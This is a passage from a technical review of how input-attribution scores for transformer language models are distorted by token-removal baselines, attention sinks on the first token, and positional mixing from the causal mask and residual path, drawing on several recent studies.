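The second term attributes the effect of the position vector to the word. Software can produce either version, depending on whether it takes derivatives with respect to the embedding before or after the position vector is added, so a study needs to report which one it used.

RoPE models have no position vector to keep or drop, because they encode position by rotating queries and keys inside attention. A baseline of repeated mask or padding tokens still has queries and keys to rotate. With a zero baseline, the queries and keys may be zero, so rotation has no effect and the causal mask is the only source of order.

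Zero baselines have a further problem in most current models, which rescale each position's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. Shrinking an embedding to a half or a tenth therefore makes almost no difference to what that layer receives, unless the vector becomes so short that a small constant in the normalisation matters. The embedding does shrink on the residual path, so points along the line still differ, but a large part of the change may occur very close to $\alpha=0$, where five evenly spaced steps would miss it. This could be one reason why integrated gradients did badly for Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, who did not vary the baseline.

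### Rewriting with a second model

A second language model can propose a replacement that reads naturally. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) builds an attribution method on this idea. The method starts by giving each token in the prompt a random score. It then replaces a random 30% of the tokens with predictions from RoBERTa and measures how far the probability of the original next token falls. If the fall is large, it raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others. It repeats these steps until it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the original next token is still among the model's top three predictions.

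On six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, it did better than seven other attribution methods on two perturbation-based measures of faithfulness. Two other sources of replacement words performed poorly. RoBERTa splits text into the same tokens as those six models. If a model uses a different tokeniser, a replacement word may take up more or fewer tokens than the original and shift the tokens after it.

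RoBERTa reads in both directions, so it knows what follows the gap. An autoregressive rewriter that has read only as far as the gap does not. With $v$ the substitute for token $i$, the two rewriters give different scores:

$$s_i^{\text{both}}=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q(\cdot\mid x_{<i},\,x_{>i})}\,f(x_{i\to v})$$

$$s_i^{\text{left}}=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p(\cdot\mid x_{<i})}\,f(x_{i\to v})$$

If "York" is removed from "the New York City subway", a rewriter given the rest of the prompt, including "City", will put "York" back nearly every time. The score will then be close to zero, however much the model uses the word, because it measures only what "York" adds to the rest of the prompt. A rewriter given only "the New" may fill in "Zealand" or "Orleans", and the score can be large. This second method matches the model's own computation more closely, because the model also computes its state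 at "York" without access to "City".

But the left-only substitute is picked without using the words that come next. After "My dog", it may well be "is", which gives "My dog is chased your cat". This reads naturally up to position 3 but becomes ungrammatical at position 4. Regenerating the rest of the sentence would fix that, but it would change more than one word. The two-sided rewriter suits a study of what a finished prompt contains, while the left-only one suits a study of how the prediction could have developed from that point.

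Fluent substitutes can also add evidence for a different label. In a hostile review, a model may fill the gap in "a ___ film" with "great", and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. This probably explains why substitutes proposed by another model came last in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. They measured familiarity by the accuracy that remained after replacement, which falls when an ordinary word points to a different label. Fluent rewrites come first when familiarity is measured by the probability of the text.

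### Does unnatural text make the scores wrong?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used that second measure in the most direct study of replacements in an autoregressive model. They tested two versions of Google's Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned separately for each classification dataset and one instruction-tuned for general use. The datasets were SST-2 (short film-review excerpts), IMDB (full reviews) and AG-News (four news topics).

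They first trained three editor models, based on Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B, to fill gaps in a text so that it matched a given label. Each training example consisted of a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, the correct label, a marker and the original text. In the test, an attribution method marked the 10% of tokens it ranked as most important to Gemma's decision, and an editor rewrote them to fit Gemma's second-choice label. If Gemma's answer didn't flip, the share of tokens rewritten rose by ten percentage points at a time, up to 50%. A method counted as more faithful if fewer tokens had to change to flip the answer. The editors are autoregressive, but they received the whole masked text before writing, so they could use the words on both sides of each gap.

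An input counted as out of distribution if its negative log-likelihood under the Gemma version in question exceeded a threshold. Negative log-likelihood is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. The threshold was the 99th percentile among 200 original texts per dataset, so about 1% of those texts exceed it. The ranges below cover six attribution methods on SST-2, with each method's result averaged over 200 examples and five levels of replacement.

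| Replacement for the marked tokens | Out of distribution, instruction-tuned | Out of distribution, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | 97.3–100% | 0.6–3.4% |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Attention set to zero | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Deletion | 19.9–83.8% | 0.3–2.3% |
| GPT-J-6B editor | 5.2–10.9% | 0.4–2.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 0.8–2.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 0.7–1.7% | 0.7–1.4% |

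AG-News gave a similar picture for the instruction-tuned model, while the highest share for the fine-tuned one was 8.8%, after deletion.

The choice of replacement also changed which attribution method looked best. For each example, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by the share of tokens needed to flip the label, then compared the rankings across the seven replacements. All seven gave similar rankings with the fine-tuned model, but with the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors' rankings agreed well with one another.

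With the editors, the simple gradient-norm scores did best on the fine-tuned model's SST-2 decisions, requiring changes to 32% to 36% of the tokens, compared with 44% to 46% for random selection. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than random. On the instruction-tuned model, all the methods required changes to between 40% and 46% of the tokens on SST-2, and none consistently beat random selection on AG-News.

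Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh are right to warn that, on a general-purpose model, a ranking of attribution methods can depend on how the study removes tokens. Their explanation is weaker. They attribute the problem to next-token training and write that removing or masking tokens tends to work well for masked language models, but they tested no bidirectional model. Hase and colleagues did, and found large losses there too. Both versions of Gemma have the same causal mask and position encoding, so the mask can't explain why the share of out-of-distribution inputs ranges from almost none to almost all between them.

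Part of the contrast may come from the measure itself. An unknown token to which Gemma gives a probability of one in a billion adds 20.7 to the text's negative log-likelihood, so a result near 100% is almost guaranteed. Setting attention to zero leaves the text unchanged but gives the model less context for predicting it, so the text's likelihood would fall even if the model handled missing tokens perfectly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that the fine-tuned model is more resilient to damaged input. But with mask tokens, at most 0.5% of the altered texts exceeded a threshold that about 1% of ordinary texts exceed. Since the measure rates masked text as more normal than real text, it has probably stopped tracking naturalness. They also note that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such changes.

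A model may still label improbable text reliably, just as a reader can tell that "a clear [unknown] of purpose" is praise. A direct test would replace words that plainly don't matter and count how often the label flips, as Jain and colleagues did with irrelevant patches.

Agreement between the three editors is suggestive, but all of them were trained in the same way and instructed to reverse the label. Because of that instruction, they test whether changing certain words can reverse the classifier's decision, while unknown tokens test whether the decision stays the same without those words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may reverse the decision by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier.

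Deletion disrupts the text more for some methods than for others. About 20% of the shortened texts were out of distribution when the deleted tokens were selected by gradient norm, compared with 84% when they were selected by gradient × input. A method that happens to pick the words holding a sentence together may do more damage to the text, and researchers could mistake that damage for faithfulness.

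### Why SHAP is more exposed

Occlusion removes one token at a time, whereas SHAP averages over subsets of the other tokens and gives every subset size the same total weight. In a 20-token prompt, these subsets contain between zero and 19 tokens, so half the weight falls on comparisons in which at least ten of the 19 other tokens are missing. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, fits a linear model to a sample of such inputs, so if the language model responds oddly to badly damaged text, that directly affects the scores. Deleting the missing tokens also shifts the positions of the remaining ones by amounts that vary from sample to sample.

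Removing many tokens at once increases a method's exposure to out-of-distribution inputs, but that alone doesn't determine how good its scores will be. KernelSHAP did poorly with Gemma, but it also did no better than random on the fine-tuned model, where hardly any inputs counted as out of distribution. LIME also removes many tokens at once, yet it was the best of the methods that score each token in the BERT experiments by Hase and colleagues. They hid the removed tokens from attention, which may have helped.

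SHAP also obeys a symmetry axiom. If two tokens make the same difference to every subset, they must receive the same score:

$$f(S\cup\{i\})=f(S\cup\{j\})\ \text{ for all } S\not\ni i,j\quad\Rightarrow\quad\phi_i=\phi_j$$

The axiom doesn't require the model to ignore word order. It treats each token and its position as a unit, so the same word at positions 2 and 9 can receive different scores. The axiom matters when two tokens carry the same information. Suppose a review contains "bad" twice, and the probability of a negative label is 0.9 with either or both copies and 0.5 with neither. SHAP gives each copy 0.2, even though the second copy could attend to the first but not vice versa.

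A researcher who wants scores that follow the reading order could add the tokens from left to right:

$$\phi_i^{\text{left}}=f(x_1,\dots,x_i)-f(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The first "bad" then gets 0.4 and the second gets nothing. Every shortened prompt is an unbroken opening of the original, so it has no gaps or shifted tokens, although some stop mid-sentence. Cífka and Liutkus (2023) instead lengthen the context backwards from the words nearest the prediction, which would favour the second "bad". Zhao and Shan report Cífka and Liutkus's warning that a high score means that a token adds new information, not that it is more important. Symmetry is suitable for asking what a finished prompt contains, but not for asking when the model first had the information.

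### Correcting the output instead of the input

The newest remedy leaves the substitutes alone. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, accept that damaged inputs distort a model's answers and correct the answers afterwards. If a classifier gives raw scores $z$ for $m$ classes, their method, MCal, replaces them with

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ contain $m^2+m$ adjustable numbers. Training chooses them so that the corrected answer for a damaged input matches the model's answer for the intact input as often as possible. The model itself doesn't change. The training problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing input, because the bias depends on how much is missing.

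They measure the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class on damaged and on intact inputs:

$$\text{bias}=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{class frequencies, damaged}\,\big\|\,\text{class frequencies, intact}\bigr)$$

The result is zero if the frequencies are identical. The tests covered eight medical datasets of scans, tables and exam questions. The tests on exam questions used an autoregressive model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and replaced each missing word with the string "UNKWORDS". MCal often left less bias than retraining the model on damaged inputs, with a small fraction of the computation and no loss of accuracy. Retraining left less bias on the brain scans, and usually also when MCal had only one correction for all levels of damage. Retraining worked poorly on Llama, leaving a bias of 0.170 and 0.152 on the two sets of questions, compared with 0.027 or less on every set of scans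 and tables. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP also picked out better sets of features after calibration, as measured by sufficiency.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial. Their measure supports this only for class frequencies, which can be right while many individual answers are wrong. The scores also describe the corrected model. This is consistent if people use that model, as Sridhar and colleagues intend, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the original. The correction also doesn't restore token positions. "UNKWORDS" is probably several tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so each replacement may lengthen the prompt.

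The method suits multiple-choice questions better than open text. With four possible answers, the correction has 20 parameters. For next-token prediction over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it would have more than 16 billion, twice as many as the model itself. Sridhar and colleagues recognise the risk of overfitting and suggest using only the diagonal of $W$. This reduces the count to about 256,000, but the correction can then no longer move probability from one particular token to another.

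## Why is the first token a special case?

Trained autoregressive models usually give their first token a large share of all attention, whichever token it is, making it an attention sink. Deleting a word from the middle of a prompt mostly affects the positions that were using that word, but deleting the first token can also disable the sink, which most attention heads use at every later position.

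### Where unused attention goes

Because attention weights must sum to one, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which is normally at position 1 in Gemma's input.

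The BOS token has the smallest value vector in the attention head. If that token gets 95% of the attention, the head's output is therefore small, and the residual path passes the state on almost unchanged.

Position 1 suits the role of attention sink because every position can attend to it and later text can't change its state. Sinks also occur in models that aren't autoregressive. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers* that sinks fall on the classification token at the front, the separator token and full stops in BERT, and on background patches in vision models.

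Sinks develop during training. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of text but at different context lengths. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer sequences had many more.

The first token's state also tends to contain a few enormous values, known as massive activations. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) uses a common definition, which counts a value as massive if it is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the layer's median. These values come mainly from the feed-forward network of an early layer, and the residual path carries them through later layers.

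### How much attention does the first token get?

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) examined eight layers of the smallest GPT-2 on 40-token texts. Averaged over those layers, tokens in the second half of the text gave 56.3% of their attention to the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 15-billion-parameter model trained for comparison, the first token received 46.7% of attention across all layers and 83% in layer 21.

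Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. The share was 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The last figure is a share of heads, although their introduction describes it as a share of attention. It implies that at least 63% of all attention in the 405B model went to the first token. They measured the first 64 tokens of each text, where equal attention to every available token would have given the first token about 7%.

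*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) altered the BOS token in a more recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and lowered the token's share by 52 percentage points, so that share must have been at least 52% before the change.

### What happens without the BOS token?

The damage depends on how the developers packed the training data. Training software usually joins documents end to end and cuts them into fixed-length sequences. A special token marks the boundaries between documents, so it can appear anywhere in a sequence unless the developers also fix one at the start. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models with several of these packing methods, then ran each model with and without the special token before the text. They counted an attention head as a sink head if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average.

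| Special token in training | Sink heads with it | Sink heads without it | Loss with it | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only between documents | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| At both ends of each document, no attention across documents | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Always first in the sequence | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Always first, no attention across documents | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

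A rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,900. The BOS token is identical in every text, so it holds no information about any particular text, but an occlusion study of this model would still give it a very large attribution score.

In the second row, the share of sink heads falls from 83% to 50% but the loss hardly changes, so a researcher who checked only the output would miss the drop.

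Removing the first token also changes the weights of all the others. With RoPE or ALiBi, this deletion leaves every distance between the remaining tokens as it was, so the first-layer scores stay the same and only the denominator shrinks:

$$a'_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}$$

A head that gave the sink 95% of its attention now gives every other token 20 times as much weight as before, while a head that gave the sink 10% gives them 1.11 times as much. Heads that contributed almost nothing start adding information from ordinary words, and this can change which words look important.

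Removing the BOS token affects SHAP more than occlusion. Occlusion removes it in only one run, the one that produces its own score. If SHAP treats the BOS token as removable, half the weight in every other token's score falls on comparisons without BOS.

### Do sinks make a model less sensitive to its words?

Barbero and colleagues argue that this is what sinks are for. Each layer mixes information between positions, and in a deep model or a long text, too much mixing can make the states at different positions nearly alike. A head that attends to the sink adds little to the mixture. To support the argument, they derive a limit on how strongly the final state at position $i$ responds to a small change in token $j$:

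$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_i^{(L)}}{\partial h_j^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes }j\to i}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)}$$

The sum covers every route from token $j$ to position $i$ through the $L$ layers. For each step of a route, $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention that the layer's heads give to that step, plus a term for the residual path if the step stays at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. With one head per layer and 80% of its attention on the sink, a step between two ordinary tokens contributes a factor of at most 0.2, and two such steps contribute at most 0.04.

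This is only an upper limit, so a smaller value doesn't prove that the model is less sensitive. The derivation also holds the attention weights fixed, but changing a real word alters them.

They tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. Without the BOS token, the change spread much further through the model's states. But this was one word in one prompt, and they measured internal states, not attribution scores. If Gemma's training always put the BOS token first, the change may have spread further simply because removing the token broke the model, as it did in the last two rows of the table. The increase in sink heads from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B fits their argument better, since they predicted that larger models would need stronger sinks.

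The importance of every other word may depend on whether the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token was there. Two studies of the same model and prompts can get different attribution scores because only one of their scripts added the token.

### Can the next token take over?

GPT-2 doesn't require a BOS token, so in "My dog never chased your cat" the sink can fall on "My". Ran-Milo and colleagues traced how this happens. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the position vector $p_1$ into a signal with massive activations in three of the state's 768 entries. Later layers convert that signal into a key that lines up with a fixed vector $b$, which GPT-2 adds to every query. The attention score for position 1 therefore includes a large term, $b\cdot k_1$, that is the same for every attending position.

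They tested each part by changing it and measuring the attention on position 1, which started at 56.3%. Removing $b$ lowered it to 25.1%. Disabling the key weights for the three entries lowered it to 36.7%, while disabling three random entries had no effect. Giving the first token $p_2$ instead of $p_1$ lowered it to 1.7%, nearly eliminating the sink. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left it at 56.1%, so which word comes first hardly matters.

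These results suggest that if a researcher deletes "My" and re-indexes the remaining tokens, "dog" receives $p_1$ and probably becomes the new sink. Its state then contains the massive activations, and the model may use it less as a word, so part of the score for "My" would come from losing "dog". If the researcher keeps the old indices to avoid a shift, no token has $p_1$ and the sink should almost disappear. Replacing "My" with another single-token word leaves the sink in place, so the score mainly measures the effect of changing the word.

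This may not carry over to other models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, without position encodings or without feed-forward networks, so there must be several ways for a sink to form. The next token also doesn't always become the sink when the first is deleted. In the models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed BOS token, the sink vanished instead. After deleting the first token, a researcher therefore needs to measure how much attention the new first token gets.

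### How one position distorts an average

Massive activations at the first token distort averages over positions even if a study never perturbs that token. Suppose the largest activation is 1,000 at position 1 and 1 at each of the other 39 positions in a prompt. The average is 26, which is far from the value at any position. A perturbation that doubled the activation at every ordinary position would raise this average by less than 4%. Averages of gradient × input have the same problem, because that score multiplies the gradient by the activation.

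*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) leaves the first token out of all its measurements and plots of GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. This is reasonable for describing how internal states vary with position and topic. But an attribution study is meant to find what the output depends on, and the output may depend heavily on the first token.

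### Is there anything useful in the first token?

Yoo and colleagues found that the sink affects the answers of models that take video, audio and text together. The sink's value vector is small in these models but has a definite direction, and because most positions give the sink so much weight, it adds nearly the same vector at each of them. When the researchers suppressed the sink by setting the largest entry of its key to zero, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the video benchmark AVUT fell from 65.79% to 61.31%, and a second model's accuracy on another benchmark, DailyOmni, fell from 51.71% to 37.76%.

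They also removed heads one at a time. Two heads gave the sink about the same share of attention, 76% and 78%, yet removing one improved the results and removing the other made them worse. So a head that attends mainly to the sink can still affect the results.

The shared vector, which Yoo and colleagues call a "global signal", reaches every position but doesn't summarise the prompt. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the BOS token's state was nearly identical across 500 inputs, as the causal mask implies. They then let the token attend to the whole prompt in one layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they could now identify the right input from the token's state up to 97% of the time, compared with 0.2% by guessing. This was the same change that lowered the token's share of attention by 52 points.

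A high score for an unmodified BOS token can therefore reflect a real dependence on that token without providing any information about the prompt's content. Discarding the score hides that dependence. If the first token is an ordinary word, discarding its score also loses whatever the word contributed.

### Models that don't need a sink

If sinks exist because attention has to go somewhere, a model with another way to silence a head shouldn't need one. Qiu and colleagues built such models by adding a gate to each head:

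$$o'_i=o_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g)$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, $x_i$ is the state entering the attention layer at that position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the head's output by a number near zero almost removes it at that position, regardless of which tokens the head attended to. They trained several versions of the 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each.

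| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each entry of the head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate for the whole head | 7.3% | 98 |
| On each entry, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |
| On each entry, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 |

In the fourth row, a gate that can close only halfway leaves the sink almost intact, which is strong evidence that the sink mainly serves to silence heads. A gate on the value vectors helps less, probably because it depends on the token being read, not the position reading it. That version also has few large activations but still gives the first token 29.7% of its attention, so a sink doesn't require massive activations.

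We can't tell from gating whether sinks exist to limit mixing, because a closed gate also limits mixing. To test directly whether the sink inflates the first token's perturbation score, researchers could delete that token from the input to matching models with and without gates. If the sink does inflate the score, the score should be much lower in the gated model.

### Keep it, exclude it or report it separately

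Keeping the BOS token in every run, original and perturbed, prevents most of the damage. In SHAP and LIME, the researcher doesn't list it among the removable parts. In integrated gradients, the baseline keeps the token's real embedding. The token's score is then zero, since $x_1-x'_1=0$, and the other scores still sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. Keeping the token is the best default for any model trained with it at the start of its sequences, but this doesn't show how much the model depends on the token.

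Excluding the first token from the results is less reliable because the effect depends on how the scores were computed. In occlusion, dropping one score leaves the others unchanged. In SHAP, if the sampled inputs left the first token out, this has already affected the other tokens' scores, and dropping its score doesn't undo that. Exclusion can also mislead when a study rescales the remaining scores. If the scores sum to 0.60 and the first token accounts for 0.45, rescaling the rest to sum to 0.60 multiplies each by four.

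Reporting the first token's score separately preserves it without letting it dominate the others. This works best together with the first remedy: the researcher keeps the BOS token in place while scoring the words, then runs the model once without it to measure how much the output depends on it. For a model like GPT-2, the researcher can put its end-of-document token in front of the prompt, which should move the sink off the first word. Sinha and colleagues found that a similar token improved their models' scores, so the original run needs it too.

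## Why do saliency and attention scores follow position as well as content?

Attention sinks can give the first token a high score whatever word it is, but position also affects scores later in the prompt. In autoregressive models, tokens near the beginning and end of a text tend to score higher than those in the middle, even when the words are shuffled. The average score at each position over many inputs is called a position profile. Much of its shape comes from the causal mask and the residual path, as an example with four identical tokens can show.

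### Four tokens without content

Suppose each of four positions divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier positions. Position 1 then attends only to itself, position 2 gives half its attention to each of the first two tokens, and position 4 gives a quarter to each token. After one attention layer, the state at position 4 is an even mixture of the four tokens.

In the second layer, position 4 again takes a quarter from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures. Token 1 is in all four of them, so its share is

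$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.52$$

Token 2 is in three of the mixtures and ends up with 0.27. Token 3 gets 0.15, and token 4, which is only in its own mixture, gets 0.06. This calculation is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and the last row of the product estimates how much of each input token reaches the final position.

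Real layers also pass the old state along the residual path. If half of each layer's result comes that way and half from attention, then after two layers a quarter of the final state has passed through no attention, half has passed through one attention step and a quarter through two. The share of token 4 becomes

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac1{16}=0.39$$

The four shares are now 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. They form a U-shape, although the tokens are identical. The table shows the same calculation for 16 layers.

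| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 16 | all | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1/2 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

With 16 layers, an equal split no longer keeps the later tokens' scores high, but the U-shape returns if attention supplies only a sixteenth of each layer. Attention's shares add up to 1 over all the layers in both U-shaped rows, and to between 2 and 16 in the other rows.

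### Why attention-only rollout ends at the first token

Wu and colleagues proved that the drift towards token 1 doesn't depend on uniform attention. Their theorem covers a stack of causal attention layers with one head each and no residual path, feed-forward network or position encoding. It has two assumptions: the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size at every depth, and so does the product of the value matrices over any number of layers. If $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$ in the state at position $i$ after layers $0$ to $t$, then

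$$P^{(t)}_{i1}\to 1,\qquad P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\epsilon\bigr)^t\quad\text{for } 1<j\le i$$

The two assumptions keep the attention scores within a fixed range, so softmax gives every permitted position a weight of at least some $\epsilon>0$. The causal mask keeps token $j$ out of the $j-1$ states before it. At every layer, at least $(j-1)\epsilon$ of each position's attention therefore goes to states that contain no information from token $j$, and token $j$'s largest share at any position shrinks by at least that proportion. Token 1 has no earlier positions, so its share doesn't shrink in this way. The share of every later token shrinks whatever the text is, though the text affects how fast.

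A sliding window, which limits each position to a fixed number of preceding tokens, slows the convergence without stopping it. ALiBi works against it by penalising distance. Wu and colleagues show that at distance $x$ from the predicting position, the combined weight is of the order of

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor is the number of routes between the two positions, which grows with distance, and the second is the accumulated penalty. Their product is largest near $x^*=t/(e^m-1)$, where $m$ is the head slope and $t$ is the depth. For $m=1/2$ and $t=32$, that is about 49 tokens before the prediction, and doubling the depth doubles the distance. RoPE also weakens attention with distance if a model relies on its slowly rotating pairs, but the effect is much smaller than ALiBi's.

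Attention-only rollout is a poor way to explain a deep model's output because, as layers are added, it converges on the same attribution for every prompt. Researchers who measure the influence of input tokens in trained models don't find this convergence, and Wu and colleagues left the mismatch as an open problem.

### How much does each layer mix?

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put the residual path back and let its strength vary from layer to layer:

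$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

$A^{(t)}$ describes how attention moves information between positions in layer $t$, $I$ leaves every state where it was, and $\lambda_t$ is attention's share. Wu and colleagues' theorem is the case $\lambda_t=1$, and Abnar and Zuidema used $\lambda_t=\tfrac12$. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measure it in each trained model:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert+\lVert \text{Attn}\rVert-\lVert X^{(t-1)}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert}$$

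Here $X^{(t-1)}$ is the state before the layer, $\text{Attn}$ is what attention adds, and $X^{(t)}$ is their sum. If $X^{(t-1)}$ has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, $X^{(t)}$ has length 11 and $\lambda_t$ is 2/22, or about 0.09.

For a network with unlimited depth, they prove that the outcome depends on the sum of all the $\lambda_t$. If the sum is finite, every token keeps part of its influence on the state at its own position. If it is infinite, the rollout collapses onto token 1. Any constant share, even 1/16, eventually leads to collapse because the sum grows without limit as layers are added. The proof needs boundedness assumptions much like Wu and colleagues', plus a limit on how strongly the position encoding can favour one token over another. Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem can't determine whether a particular model has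 collapsed, but it does explain why the number of layers alone is a bad guide to whether it has.

Herasimchyk and colleagues find that, at finite depth, the causal mask shifts influence towards the beginning of the sequence, while a strong residual path and a position encoding that favours recent tokens shift it towards the end. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2026) identifies the normalisation step, which they leave out, as another source of recency bias.

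These opposing effects don't have to produce a U-shape. In one of Herasimchyk and colleagues' counterexamples, token 3 gives 98% of its attention to token 2, which attends almost entirely to itself. The resulting shares are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the peak is in the middle. Huan and Yuan reach the same conclusion using a continuous version of the transformer in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026). The mask can amplify early positions and the residual path can preserve an advantage at the end, but neither guarantees a U-shape without further conditions on the model and the data.

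### Predicted and measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their rollout on ten models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE or a mixture of RoPE and no position encoding. With three text collections, this made 30 combinations, all using 256-token inputs. Their main measure of influence was the length of the gradient of the top next token's probability with respect to each embedding $e_j$, where $y$ is that top token:

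$$g_j=\bigl\lVert\nabla_{e_j}P(y\mid x)\bigr\rVert_2$$

They averaged $g_j$ over the prompts and rescaled the averages to sum to one. As a check, they also set the embedding of one token at a time to zero, leaving the other tokens in place, and recorded the absolute change in the raw score of $y$.

Two profiles were compared by the average distance influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

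| Rollout | Mean distance to gradient profile (30 settings) | Mean distance to blank-out profile (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Half attention, half residual | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured mixing | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In a 256-token text, a distance of 0.62 corresponds to moving the influence by about 158 positions, and 0.09 to about 23. The two measured profiles are 0.06 apart, so the new rollout is almost as close to each of them as they are to each other.

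The ALiBi results are more telling than the RoPE results because Herasimchyk and colleagues could remove all content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask, the fixed distance penalties and the measured mixing. The resulting calculation came within 0.03 of the gradient profile of Falcon-RW-7B on one text collection and within 0.02 for MPT-30B, though MPT-7B was less close at 0.15. Removing the content would also cancel RoPE's rotations, so for RoPE models they used attention contributions averaged over many texts, which still contain whatever patterns the model learned in training.

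At 2,048 tokens, the advantage of measured mixing varies by model. For the RoPE models, it gave distances of 0.04 to 0.12, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for the half-and-half rule. For two of the ALiBi models, the two methods differed by only 0.01 or 0.02.

They also tested whether changing the mixing would change the profile. Using only measurements from the unmodified models, they predicted the effect of multiplying every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2. The rollout correctly predicted whether influence at the beginning and at the end would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons across six models. This suggests that the match is not just a coincidence between two U-shaped curves.

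### A U-shape before training

Because the mixing shares come from trained models, training could still be the source of the U. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, raises this objection and studies networks with random weights instead. Before training, queries and keys have no systematic relation to each other, so every permitted position gets roughly equal attention. The four-token calculation is then a reasonable model of the real network, and Chowdhury derives a general formula for it. Without the residual path, the influence of a token at relative position $x$ (0 for the beginning, 1 for the end) after $H$ layers is

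$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

The curve of a token's influence against its position is flat with one layer, but with two or more it rises without limit towards the beginning of the text. The residual path adds a spike at the last token and mixes in the curves for fewer attention steps.

The gradients of an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens of input followed the predicted U-shape, with a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, since rotating random vectors only gives other random vectors. Untrained GPT-2 models had the same U-shape. After training, the profile was still U-shaped but also had sharp local spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, spikes appeared at the joins in the trained model but not in the untrained one, so a trained model's gradients follow content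 as well as position.

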